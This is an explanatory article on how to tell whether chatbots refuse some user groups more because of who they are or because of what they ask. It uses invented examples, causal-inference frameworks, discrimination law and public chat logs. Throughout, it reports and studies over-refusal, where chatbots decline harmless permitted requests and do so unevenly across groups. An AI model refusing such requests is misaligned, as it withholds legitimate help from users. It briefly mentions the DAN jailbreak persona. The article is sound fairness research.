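# Separating disparate treatment from confounding in chatbot refusals with partially linear models

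## What a refusal gap between user groups can and cannot show

Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT to decline some requests, such as those for help making a weapon, and this training also causes them to refuse harmless requests that look similar. Sometimes chatbots refuse one group of users more often than another, such as speakers of a particular dialect, people from one country, or women compared with men. This gap can arise because the model treats the same request differently depending on who sends it, or because the groups ask for different things. A count of refusals by group does not distinguish these causes, which need different fixes. If the model reacts to a user's name, the developer has to stop it from doing so, but if the groups differ only in what they ask, the developer has to decide whether the rules for refusing are too broad.

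### Refusals and group signals

A refusal is a response that declines the request. Hard refusals do so outright, as in "I can't help with that". Soft refusals evade or stall, so the user gets a reply but not what they asked for.

The measured refusal rate depends heavily on what an auditor counts as a refusal. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports results for 13 models on 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. It separates outright refusals from "pivots", which help with some goal other than the user's, and from replies that only ask for clarification. Outright refusal rates ranged from 1.7% to 4.3%. Kimi K3 refused 2.4% of the prompts outright, pivoted on 1.3% and asked for clarification on 1.4%, so an auditor who counted all three would report 5.1%. Some clarifying questions are sincere, but *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026),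 a study of how models respond to a user's dialect and to a stated identity, argues that stalling with such questions amounts to a refusal. In its data, clarifying questions clustered in conversations where the user had stated an identity, although the underlying prompts were the same.

Refusals are uncommon in ordinary traffic and concentrated in a small part of it. Reflection AI's own model, Beam, refused or pivoted on 94.7% of requests that human annotators had labelled clearly harmful, and complied with 87.7% of clearly harmless requests from the same sensitive subject areas. A group's overall refusal rate therefore depends heavily on what share of its requests fall in the sensitive part of traffic.

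A chatbot can respond to a user's gender, race or nationality only through a group signal, meaning anything that points, rightly or wrongly, to a group, such as a stated identity, a first name, a stored memory, a dialect or a language. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) notes that ChatGPT's memory feature can keep a name from an earlier chat and that another chatbot, Pi, asks every user for one. If a woman has a name that the model associates with men, any difference in treatment will depend on the name rather than on her gender.

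The users who send a request are also distinct from the people it is about, and much of the research on unequal refusals concerns the people it is about. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about people with a history of mental illness, some American and some North Korean. Llama 3.1 refused 43 times out of 60 when the person was North Korean and 20 times out of 60 when the person was American. This is a difference in request content, and it would have affected anyone who asked about the North Korean. Request content and user identity overlap when people write about themselves. In an example from *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama-3-8B refused the sentence "Judaism is my heritage and my identity", which is both the content of the request and a signal of who is writing.

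### The raw gap in an invented example

The raw gap is the difference in refusal rates between two groups before any adjustment. We can conclude little from it alone, as an invented example shows. Groups A and B each send a chatbot 10,000 requests. Group A sends 9,000 benign requests and 1,000 sensitive ones, while group B sends 7,000 benign and 3,000 sensitive.

Suppose first that the chatbot refuses 2% of benign requests and 30% of sensitive ones, whoever sends them. A's users get 180 + 300 = 480 refusals, a rate of 4.8%. B's users get 140 + 900 = 1,040, a rate of 10.4%, so the raw gap is 5.6 percentage points. B's users are refused more than twice as often, but moving any of them into group A, with the same requests, would not change their chance of a refusal.

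Statisticians call this confounding, meaning that another difference between the groups, here the content of their requests, produces the gap. With 10,000 independent requests per group, the standard error of the gap is only about 0.4 points, so sampling error does not explain the 5.6-point gap. More data would reduce that error further, but the gap would still not be evidence about whether the chatbot treats the groups differently.

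Now suppose the chatbot refuses B's users more readily, refusing 4% of their benign requests and 34% of their sensitive ones, but treats A's users as before. B's overall refusal rate rises to 13.0% and the raw gap to 8.2 points.

| Invented case | Benign requests | Sensitive requests | Refusal rate, benign | Refusal rate, sensitive | Refusals | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 30% | 480 | 4.8% |
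| B, with the same treatment as A | 7,000 | 3,000 | 2% | 30% | 1,040 | 10.4% |
| B, with worse treatment than A | 7,000 | 3,000 | 4% | 34% | 1,300 | 13.0% |

The middle row lets us split the 8.2-point gap in two. The difference in requests accounts for 5.6 points, the rise from A's 4.8% to the middle row's 10.4%. The difference in treatment accounts for the other 2.6 points, from 10.4% to 13.0%, or 260 extra refusals (140 of benign requests and 120 of sensitive ones). The 2.6 is an average over the requests that B sends (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4), and A's mix would give a slightly smaller number. Once the chatbot treats B's users worse, nobody observes the middle row. The auditor sees only 4.8% and 13.0% and has to estimate the refusal rate that B's users would have had under A's treatment.

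A raw gap of zero does not rule out disparate treatment. If B's rate stays at 10.4% and the chatbot refuses 7% of benign requests and 41% of sensitive requests from A's users, A's overall rate is 6.3 + 4.1 = 10.4%. The overall rates are equal even though the chatbot refuses A's users more often than B's for both kinds of request.

User groups can differ in what they ask chatbots. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who were paid to share their ChatGPT histories. Health made up 17.3% of the Brazilian conversations and 10.1% of the Indian ones, and religion emerged as a theme only in Nigeria and Pakistan. Only one difference in topic between women and men, in programming in Brazil, survived a correction for the number of comparisons. The participants were online gig workers,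 two thirds of them men, and a conversation's topic doesn't establish whether a request was sensitive, so an auditor cannot use these figures to work out how much of a given refusal gap is confounding. They do give an auditor more reason to suspect confounding when comparing countries than when comparing women and men.

The same problem arises in tests of how models treat groups mentioned in prompts. Some groups appear more often in a benchmark's toxic prompts and others in its benign ones, and *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* concludes that this imbalance inflates some of the raw estimates. After an adjustment for toxicity, gaps of up to 1.16% remained in Llama-3-8B and up to 2.16% in Teuken.

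### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

A chatbot shows disparate treatment when it responds differently to the same request because of the group signal. In the example, the 2.6 points are disparate treatment and the 5.6 points are not. The term comes from American discrimination law. Under the definition in the National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004), it occurs when a person fares worse because of race, for example by missing out on a job. Lawyers often connect it with intent, but it can be measured without establishing intent, which is useful when studying a language model. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) defines the quantity as the effect of changing only the group that the decision-maker perceives. Its example is a prosecutor who reads the same incident report with "white" replaced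 by "Black".

Disparate impact is the harm that a rule does to a group without referring to the group. The National Research Council's example is an employer who turns away everyone with an arrest record, hires fewer people from disadvantaged racial groups as a result, and gains little by it. The concept allows for justification, so a sufficiently compelling reason for the rule would clear the employer of discrimination. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) explains that European lawyers make nearly the same distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

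So whether the 5.6 points are justified depends on what B's sensitive requests are. A refusal rate of 30% may be too low if they are attempts at fraud, but if they are questions about medication or religious law, the same rule withholds a useful service from B's users for no good reason. Overbroad rules are a real possibility, since Beam complied with only 70.8% of gray-area requests that annotators had judged harmless. Somebody has to read the requests to judge whether the content rule is sensible, because no method for separating treatment from content can show that.

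Neither part of the gap necessarily breaks a law. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) points out that many uses of generative AI don't lead to the kinds of decisions that existing discrimination law covers, such as hiring or lending. The EU's Racial Equality Directive (EUR-Lex) covers goods and services but excludes differences of treatment based on nationality, which matters for any comparison of countries. In the United States, the legal standing of disparate impact is in dispute. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced its opinion that the federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment violate the Constitution. The opinion does not amend the underlying statute or end private and state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

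### Two ways to separate the parts

An auditor who wants the 2.6-point figure has to fill in the middle row of the table, using either records or an experiment.

With records, the auditor adjusts logged conversations for their content. In the example, this means comparing refusal rates within each type of request, 4% with 2% for benign requests and 34% with 30% for sensitive ones, and averaging the differences, weighted by the proportion of B's requests that are of each type. Gaebler and colleagues call this benchmark analysis, and researchers have long applied it to loans and criminal charges. Real requests, however, are texts that differ in too many ways to sort into a table. A partially linear model handles this by giving the group a single coefficient and adjusting for content with a flexible function learned from the data. It goes wrong if the log lacks something that drives refusals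 and differs between the groups, such as an attached file, or if some kinds of request come from only one group. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, adjusts real chat logs in a related way, using the text of the first message and a score for how risky it is, but he studies whether users leave after a refusal and does not compare groups of users.

The experiment is the counterfactual audit, which sends the same request again with only the group signal changed. Social scientists have long used this method with job applications. In a well-known 2004 study cited by Eloundou and colleagues, fictitious applicants with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctly black-sounding ones. Eloundou and colleagues applied the method to ChatGPT by replaying stored requests as if the user had a different name. They used only the first message of each chat, because a different first reply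 might have changed what the user wrote next. In the invented example, the auditor would send B's 10,000 requests once under an A identity and once under a B identity, and would find refusal rates of about 10.4% and 13.0%. One pair of replies would prove nothing, since language models answer with some randomness; Kireyev's logs contain identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Over many pairs, content cannot confound the comparison, because it is the same on both sides. But the audit measures only the effect of the signal that the auditor chose to vary. If the chatbot reacts to B's dialect and the audit changes only the name, the audit will find no difference, even though B's users still get 260 extra refusals.

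The company that runs a chatbot can usually both analyse its logs and run an audit. Outside researchers seldom have the logs. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella complain that the platforms publish only summary statistics, which nobody else can re-analyse, and Eloundou and colleagues concede that the privacy of the chats prevents others from directly reproducing their results. Outsiders can still send public prompts to a live model under different identities, so an audit is the only choice for most of them, unless they persuade users to donate their histories, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did. Even the company needs an audit when only one group ever sends a certain kind of request. If none of group A's users made such a request, the company can't learn from its logs how the chatbot would have responded to them, but an auditor can send the request under a group A identity.

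Once a provider withdraws a model, researchers can study it only through its logs. Kireyev gives this as one reason for working from records, noting that nobody can run new experiments on the GPT-4 of March 2023 but its conversations can still be analysed. Auditors also have to rely on logs when they cannot convincingly imitate a signal, such as the memory a chatbot has built up over months of use by a real person.

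## Choosing the group effect to estimate

The 2.6-point figure in the invented example depends on what the auditor chooses to change. The middle row of the table kept B's requests and applied A's treatment to them. An auditor could instead ask what would happen if B's users had grown up in group A, in which case many would have sent different requests, or if they had typed the same requests in A's dialect. All three are effects of "being in group B", but they can differ in size and even in sign, so the phrase is ambiguous until the auditor specifies what changes and when.

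### From a trait to its perception

The effect of a drug is the difference between patients' outcomes with and without it, other things being equal. It is hard to say what the corresponding change would be for race, gender or nationality. Weinberger (2023) argues in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that there are often too many possible changes rather than too few. A researcher could imagine changing a person's appearance, how others see that person in one setting, or whether the person lives in a society with racial disparities, and each change would have different effects. A rejected job applicant who complains of discrimination is presumably not asking about a whole life lived as a person of another race, since in that life she might never have applied.

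*Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) proposed studying the perception of a trait instead of the trait itself. Nobody can change an applicant's race, but an experimenter can change the name on the application and so change what the employer believes about the applicant's race. Treatment then occurs when the decision-maker first perceives the person's race or gender, as Greiner explains in *Timing Is Everything*, a blog post on the same research. An analyst can hold fixed whatever happened earlier as background.

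Greiner allows this only if we are willing to clear the decision-maker of responsibility for everything before that moment. The law usually does so for employers, so a study of hiring can take applicants' education as given even if schools discriminated. He contrasts this with a university that spends less on women's sports because its female students show less interest. Earlier stereotyping probably shaped that interest, and we might want the university to counteract this effect rather than take the students' interest as given. Choosing the moment therefore partly means judging what the decision-maker is responsible for.

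### The second-stage effect

Gaebler and colleagues turn this idea into a formula, using the prosecutor who reads an incident report. The police first decide whom to arrest, and the prosecutor then decides whom to charge. The quantity they want, which they call the second-stage sample average treatment effect, is

E[Y(b) − Y(w) | M = 1].

M = 1 means the police arrested the person. Y(b) is the charging decision (1 for a charge, 0 for none) if the prosecutor perceives the person as Black, and Y(w) is the decision on the same case if the prosecutor perceives the person as white. E is the average over everyone arrested. The police may have discriminated in their arrests or written harsher reports about Black suspects, but this effect measures only the discrimination that the prosecutor adds.

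The total effect is broader because it involves changing the perceived race at both stages, so it also includes Black suspects whom the officer would not have arrested had he thought they were white. Gaebler and colleagues point out that the distinction between the two effects depends on when the analysis starts. If it starts with the arrest decision, the combined discrimination in arresting and charging is a total effect. If it starts earlier, when an officer first spots someone, the same quantity is a second-stage effect among the people the officer stopped.

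Each case reveals only one of Y(b) and Y(w), because the prosecutor saw only one version of the report. To fill in the other, the analyst needs an assumption called subset ignorability:

Y(z) ⊥ Z | X, M = 1, for z = b and z = w.

Z is the race that the prosecutor perceived, X is everything else the analyst knows about the case, and ⊥ means "is independent of". The assumption is that, among arrested people whose cases have the same X, those the prosecutor saw as Black and those the prosecutor saw as white would have been charged at equal rates if the prosecutor had seen them all as Black, and also at equal rates if the prosecutor had seen them all as white. The assumption fails if prosecutors read witness statements that the analyst doesn't have and such statements turn up more often in white suspects' cases. Given subset ignorability and overlap between the groups, benchmark analysis recovers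 the second-stage effect.

### The chatbot as second decider

A chatbot fits the prosecutor's place quite well.

| | Prosecutor | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier stage | Police make arrests and write reports | A person's life and needs lead to a request |
| M = 1 | The case reaches the prosecutor | The request reaches the model |
| Z | Race as the prosecutor perceives it | Group signal in the model's input |
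| X | Charges, criminal history, the officer's account | Request content and the rest of the input |
| Y | Charge or no charge | Refusal or no refusal |

What people ask a chatbot depends on their lives, which depend partly on the groups they belong to. If we measure the effect of group membership from birth, request content is one of its consequences, and holding content fixed removes part of the total effect. An auditor may instead want the second-stage effect, measured from when the model receives its input. The auditor can then adjust for content, because replacing an A name with a B name in the chatbot's memory cannot alter a message the user has already typed.

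Somebody must be able, in principle, to change the signal and leave the request alone, which is easy with a stored name and much harder with a dialect. The model can still process the signal and the request together, just as a prosecutor finds the suspect's race and the facts of the case in one document.

Gaebler and colleagues' formula averages the effect over everyone who reached the second stage. In the example, that is all 20,000 requests, 16,000 benign and 4,000 sensitive, so the effect is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 points. This is how much higher the refusal rate would be if every request carried a B signal than if every request carried an A signal. The earlier figure of 2.6 points averages over B's requests alone. An auditor who wants to know how many extra refusals B's users received needs this figure.

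The 5.6 points that come from content may not all be an effect of belonging to group B. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) divides a gap between groups into direct, indirect and spurious effects. In its example, a language model writes profiles of job applicants. Sex may affect the salary in the profile directly, or indirectly through education, while an age difference between the men and women supplied to the model produces a spurious association. For refusals, the second-stage effect is the direct one. An indirect effect arises when life in group B leads people to ask more sensitive questions. If B's users are younger, and young people ask more such questions, the resulting gap is spurious. The 5.6 points may combine indirect and spurious effects in any proportion, and a log of requests does not show why people asked their questions.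 An auditor of disparate treatment can leave the proportion unresolved, as long as nobody reads the 5.6 points as the effect of growing up in B.

### After the first reply

Once the chatbot has replied, it is both the first and the second decider, like a police officer who is also the prosecutor, because its first answer shapes the user's next message. Gaebler and colleagues warn that discrimination is hard to measure when a single decider makes both decisions, as when the same officer stops a person and then uses force.

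In the case of worse treatment, the chatbot refuses 280 of B's 7,000 benign requests, whereas it would have refused 140 under A's treatment. Suppose every refused user tries again and adds a reason for asking, and the chatbot refuses half of these second messages regardless of the user's group. An auditor who compares second messages with the same content finds a 50% refusal rate for both groups and concludes that the signal has no effect. But B's users receive 140 second refusals instead of 70. The comparison misses the extra 70 because worse treatment in the first turn led those users to make a second attempt. Some users may also give up after a refusal, so the auditor would see second messages only from the more persistent ones.

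The simplest remedy is to analyse only first messages, as Eloundou and colleagues did in their audit of ChatGPT. The auditor can also adjust for the first message alone and count every refusal in the conversation, which estimates the cumulative effect of the signal from the first message onward. For the benign requests, this would give 420 refusals, compared with 210 under A's treatment.

Neither remedy accounts for the effects of earlier conversations. A user who met several refusals in March may word April's requests more cautiously or stop asking about some subjects. This matters for Greiner's condition because it is reasonable to clear a developer of responsibility for why people in one country ask more about medication, but less reasonable to clear it of responsibility for what users learned to expect from its own chatbot. An estimate from April's first messages measures the signal's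 effect for the requests people now send, but misses any effect that earlier refusals had on those requests. Comparing the first messages of new accounts would reduce this problem, but the sample would be smaller and less typical.

### What the model saw

Unmeasured confounding is easier to rule out for chatbots than for prosecutors. A prosecutor may act on a telephone call or a rumour that no file records, but a language model's reply depends only on the model, its input and the random draws that select each word. A user's income or motives can affect the reply only through the input. An auditor who has the complete input and knows which version of the model produced the reply therefore has no unmeasured confounder, because nothing outside the input both differs between the groups and influences refusals. Subset ignorability, which usually has to be assumed for human decision-makers, follows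 here from how the system works.

Gaebler and colleagues simulated a jurisdiction where the police discriminate when they make arrests, and the prosecutor sees only the suspect's race, criminal history and the officer's report. They generated 10,000 datasets of 100,000 people for each of 25 combinations of police and prosecutor discrimination. When the analyst had everything the prosecutor saw, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 94% to 96% of the time, however strongly the police discriminated. When the analyst lacked the officer's report, the intervals contained the true effect only 1% to 30% of the time, and the estimates were too low. Black suspects were less often seen committing a crime, so an analyst without the reports could not tell that prosecutors were charging them on weaker evidence.

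Most chat logs put the auditor in the unfavourable situation, because they contain the messages and little else. Three parts of the input are often missing:

- **The system prompt**, which is the set of instructions that a developer or business places before the conversation. Suppose B's users mostly reach the chatbot through an employer's app whose system prompt tells it to decline medical questions. Without the prompt, the auditor will mistake the employer's rule for a reaction to B's users.
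- **Memory** from earlier chats. A stored note that the user comes from country B is a group signal, and its effect belongs in the estimate. A stored note that the user recently asked about explosives is a potential confounder. The auditor needs to know which kind of note the memory holds.
- **Account data**, such as age, country or type of subscription. The company's software may add these to the input or use them to choose which model answers.

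An auditor who cannot obtain a missing item can still work out how strong its influence would have to be to overturn the result.

Some products also run a separate filter before or after the main model, so it can be unclear what counts as the decider. Weinberger criticizes Greiner and Rubin for tying discrimination to a particular decider and moment, since we can test for discrimination in hiring without knowing how many people sat on the committee. An auditor can likewise treat the whole product as the decider and test whether the signal changes what the user receives. Finding the responsible component matters when the developer wants to fix it.

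### Controls that stand in for the group

Even if an analyst should see everything the model saw, adjusting for everything in the log can bias the estimated group effect. Ian Ayres, a law professor at Yale, calls this problem included-variable bias, and his standard illustration is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees, and the Court found that the diploma had little to do with doing the job. A regression that controls for diplomas would shrink the racial gap in promotions, perhaps to nothing, even though the diploma rule was the practice being challenged.

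Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, measured how much the choice of controls matters in 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York. Before adjustment, the odds of being frisked were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic pedestrians as for white pedestrians. Controlling for every recorded circumstance lowered the ratio to about 1.2, while controlling only for the estimated probability that the person was carrying a weapon raised it to about 2. The full set of controls included items such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some racial groups but which hardly predicted weapons.

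The estimates of 2 and 1.2 can both be correct, because they measure different effects. Jung and colleagues also built a synthetic dataset in which race had no direct influence on the decision to frisk. The regression with all the controls found almost no difference between the groups, correctly indicating no disparate treatment. There was still disparate impact, because the simulated officers responded to circumstances that had little to do with weapons, and the regression on risk alone captured it with odds ratios near the true values of 1.6 and 1.7.

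The invented chatbot is another example. In the case where it treats both groups alike, it refuses 2% of benign and 30% of sensitive requests. Suppose that half of each group's sensitive requests are in fact harmless. The chatbot then refuses 180 + 150 = 330 of A's 9,500 harmless requests (3.5%) and 140 + 450 = 590 of B's 8,500 (6.9%). It refuses B's harmless requests twice as often, although it does not use group membership. An auditor of disparate treatment should control for whether a request is sensitive and report a difference of zero. To measure whether the refusal rule burdens B without good reason, an auditor should control only for actual harm and report the 3.5-point difference.

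The same reasoning applies to variables that describe the decision-maker. According to *Ayres uncovers hidden bias in racial stats*, Hutchins's news report of a talk by Ayres, he objected to a study of Los Angeles traffic stops that controlled for the officers' age, sex and record of complaints. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is the version of the model that answered. If B's users are more often on a free plan with a stricter model, an estimate of disparate treatment should compare users of the same model, while an estimate of disparate impact should not control for the model.

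Controls that carry the group signal distort even an estimate of disparate treatment. Jung and colleagues give the example of controlling for vocal register in a study of gender. If the group signal is a dialect and the controls include spelling or typical phrases, the regression compares B's requests with the few from A that have similar spelling or phrasing, and the controls absorb the effect. The controls should describe what the user wants and exclude features that only reveal the user's group.

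Some details both affect what the right response is and reveal the user's group. Postcodes are the classic example, since they can bear on a lending decision and also reveal race where neighbourhoods are segregated. American lenders once denied mortgages to borrowers from minority neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining, and Jung and colleagues note that an analysis that controlled for neighbourhood would find no discrimination in it. Similarly, the answer to a question about the law in a particular town depends on the town, which may also reveal the user's group. The auditor can estimate the effect with and without such details and report both figures, since the auditor can't tell from the data alone which role a detail plays.

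### Can anyone change the group alone?

Some philosophers and legal scholars reject the counterfactual approach altogether. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the counterfactual model of discrimination is wrong because calling an act discriminatory both describes and condemns it, and no causal comparison can supply the condemnation. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, apply the argument to studies of perception. In their view, perceiving a person's race brings associations that give meaning to everything else in a case file. Suppose two files, one for a Black suspect and one for a white suspect, both record an arrest in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. A prosecutor may find the white suspect's presence there surprising and the Black suspect's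 unremarkable, so matching the files on location has introduced another difference between the suspects.

Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors in one county charged 51% of Black and 50% of white people arrested for felonies. After adjustment, the Black rate was 0.8 percentage points lower than the white rate, with a confidence interval that included zero, and they concluded that perceived race had a limited effect on charging. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that this is evidence about discrimination only if prosecutors ought to treat equal records equally. One could instead think a clean record means more for someone the police are more likely to arrest. The choice of controls therefore reflects a view of fair treatment, which cannot be derived from statistics.

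Weinberger defends the experiments using Kohler-Hausmann's example of an imaginary society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and Non-Royals step off the sidewalk to let them pass. He agrees that capes do not explain why Royals have their privileges, but argues that an experimenter who dresses a Non-Royal in a cape and watches whether others step aside still learns whether people treat the two classes differently. This works because the cape reliably indicates status, and the experimenter changes it to what it would be if the person's status were different. Such a test can detect unequal treatment without a complete theory of what the status is. *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) instead divides race into elements, some of which a researcher can study separately, for example by exposing people to a single racial cue.

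Weinberger's reply is enough to justify estimating the effect of a signal on refusals. The objection has more force against how auditors interpret the estimate. A model might treat a question about fertiliser as more suspicious when the input mentions a certain nationality. Under the second-stage effect, that shift in interpretation counts as disparate treatment because the wording of the request is the same, and most people would probably agree. But suppose two users ask where to buy cannabis in identical words, one where it is legal and the other where it is banned. Only the second user is asking for help with a crime, and a chatbot that refuses only that user has not obviously wronged anyone. An auditor who calls an estimate discrimination is relying on a principle about which requests deserve the same answer, and should state that principle.

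### Deliberate rules and the legal standard

Developers sometimes want a chatbot's refusals to depend on a group signal. A developer may instruct a chatbot to decline certain requests from users who appear to be under 18, and an audit that varies the stated age will then find a large effect. This second-stage effect is real, but it comes from the developer's rule. The auditor should set aside the requests that the rule covers and estimate the effect of age on the rest, where the developer intended no difference. The auditor should also check the covered requests separately, because the chatbot may mistake adults for minors, and may do so more often for users who write in a particular dialect.

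American law seems at first to concern the same quantity as the work of Gaebler and colleagues. Greiner (2007) notes in *Potential Outcomes And Causal Effects of Immutable Characteristics* that the rules typically forbid action taken "because of" a trait, which suggests a causal inquiry. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, discussed in Phenomenal World (2019), the court asked whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been equal.

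Courts usually want evidence of intent as well. *When Machines Discriminate* (The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, 2026) therefore considers laws against disparate treatment inadequate for AI, since developers do not deliberately design most systems to discriminate. Jung and colleagues add that a claim under the Constitution's equal protection clause, which binds government bodies, typically needs documents showing an illegitimate motive as well as statistics. An estimate of 2.6 points would support a legal claim but not prove it.

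European law depends less on motive. Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive, direct discrimination occurs when someone is treated less favourably than another person is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation, on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. The words "would be" allow comparison with hypothetical treatment, and "comparable situation" corresponds roughly to X in the formula.

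As of 2026, it is unclear whether either body of law covers an ordinary refusal by a chatbot. American statutes on employment and housing could apply to a chatbot that screens job applicants or answers prospective tenants, but they do not obviously apply to one that declines to explain a drug's side effects. The European directive covers services, so it plausibly applies to a commercial chatbot, but speakers of a dialect would probably have to show that the dialect is a proxy for their ethnic origin.

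## Collecting requests and labelling refusals and groups

An auditor who analyses records needs each request, the chatbot's reply and the user's group. Outsiders seldom have a company's own logs, so they have to find this information in public logs, which were not compiled for this purpose, or in chats that users donate.

### Public chat logs

Much research on real chatbot use relies on two public logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat's creators offered free access to OpenAI's models, without a login, to anyone who agreed to share their chats. An extended release, WildChat-4.8M, covers April 2023 to July 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which analyses the log's 37,845 Australian conversations, says it records the full text, the model, the time, the language, moderation results, the user's country and state, and a hashed IP address, a code that hides the address but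 lets researchers link conversations from the same one. WildChat does not record age, gender or ethnicity, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that nobody has a clear picture of its users' demographics.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a million conversations with 25 models, collected between April and August 2023 on a free website where visitors could try and compare models. The release includes the text, the model, the language and the output of OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores messages for categories such as violence and sexual content. It has no timestamps or user identifiers, so an auditor cannot tell which conversations came from the same person, and language is the only recorded trait that could define a group. Most languages would have little data for such a comparison. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*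 (2026) counts 777,453 conversations in English, which leaves fewer than a quarter of the total for some 150 other languages.

The people in these logs are not typical users. Most visitors to the LMSYS site were hobbyists and researchers, according to Zheng and colleagues, and many came to probe the models with adversarial or explicit prompts. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. By the end of the study period, 55% of WildChat conversations asked for text generation, against 12% on Copilot, and 17% asked for a simple fact, against 49% on Copilot. Later WildChat data also contain many near-identical prompts that software probably sent. A raw gap in either log is therefore weak evidence about ordinary users. An estimate of disparate treatment is less affected because it compares similar requests, but it still averages over the requests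 that these unusual users send.

WildChat's country label comes from the user's IP address, which the model presumably never received. A comparison of countries in WildChat can therefore measure only how the model responds to clues about country in the language or wording of the messages. If an auditor could hold every word fixed, the estimated effect of country would have to be zero.

Donated histories have better group labels. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella asked their donors for their age and gender, whereas the platforms infer such traits from names in their own reports. They also have each donor's complete history, so they can reliably link that donor's conversations. But 77% of their Indian donors were men, compared with 45% of the Brazilians, and the Brazilians were typically seven years older, so comparing the two countries would partly mean comparing men with women and younger people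 with older ones.

| | WildChat-4.8M | LMSYS-Chat-1M | Donated ChatGPT histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2023 to July 2025 | April to August 2023 | December 2022 to February 2026 |
| Way to link a user's chats | Hashed IP address | None | Donor's account export |
| Possible group labels | Country, state, language | Language | Country, self-reported age and gender, language |
| Removed before release or upload | Flagged chats (public version) | Chats with personal information | Names and contact details |

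### What the filters remove

The public version of WildChat omits conversations that the moderation tool flagged, though researchers can apply for a full version. This matters because refusals are concentrated in sensitive requests. Suppose a filter removed every sensitive request from the invented log in which the chatbot treats B's users worse. The auditor would see refusal rates of 2% for A and 4% for B and miss 120 of B's 260 extra refusals.

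A filter that also checks replies would distort refusal rates more. If a user asks for a violent story, a refusal is harmless and stays in the log, but the filter may remove the conversation if the chatbot writes the story. Refusal rates then come out too high, especially for whichever group asks for such stories more often. Zheng and colleagues avoided this by keeping unsafe conversations. About 5% of their conversations contain a flagged message, and they expect the moderation tool missed many more.

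They tried to remove conversations with personal information, which may well include those in which users revealed who they were. Names in both logs are also replaced with placeholders. In an LMSYS prompt that Kireyev reproduces, the user tells the model to pretend to be "NAME_1", which stands for "do anything now". The original was almost certainly DAN, a well-known persona for getting chatbots to break their rules, which the software redacted as a person's name. The auditor therefore can't see the exact input the model received. The same problem arises when a donor's name is missing from a chat history in which ChatGPT had used it.

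### Refusals in real logs

Kireyev's RAW study, which covers 15 models, is the nearest existing analysis of refusals in these logs, but it measures how refusals affect users, not which users the models refuse. A model judge, a language model that classifies other models' output, labelled the first reply in each conversation. Kireyev represented the user's first message by an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers representing the text, and added a moderation score for its risk. He kept the messages with a measurable risk and compared the ones a model refused with similar ones it answered. One request for an episode based on the film *Encanto*, in which a character hypnotises her cousin, appears in ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which refused nine times and complied once.

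Thirteen combinations of model and data source allowed a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no distinguishable effect. Adjusting for content changed the estimates substantially for some models. Before adjustment, Koala's users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal. The estimate shrank to 3 points after adjustment, because people who send risky prompts tend to stop early whatever the reply.

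This design needs a model that sometimes refuses and sometimes answers the same prompt, which recent models may not do often. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sampled four new replies to each of many harmless prompts that six models had refused, and found both refusals and answers for only 2% to 14% of the prompts, depending on the model. Comparing user groups does not require this randomness, only similar requests from both groups.

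Several of Kireyev's precautions also apply to an audit of groups. In his largest sample, 93% of conversations came from an IP address that appeared more than once. A user's conversations resemble one another, so treating them as independent makes an estimate look too precise. Where he could, he therefore clustered the errors by user, which means calculating uncertainty as if each user, rather than each conversation, were a separate draw. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers, so he clustered near-duplicate prompts instead. For GPT-3.5 in WildChat, clustering made the standard error 6.55 times as large, and an apparent 8-point increase in further messages was no longer distinguishable from zero. The same increase in standard error would raise that of the invented 8.2-point gap from 0.4 to 2.6 points, which is as large as the treatment effect.

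The date of a request can also confound comparisons between groups. The refusal rate of one fixed version of GPT-4 Turbo rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024. Adding the date to controls that already included the content of requests hardly improved the prediction of refusals, which suggests that users had begun to ask for different things. If group B had joined the site in March, the model would have appeared much stricter towards that group.

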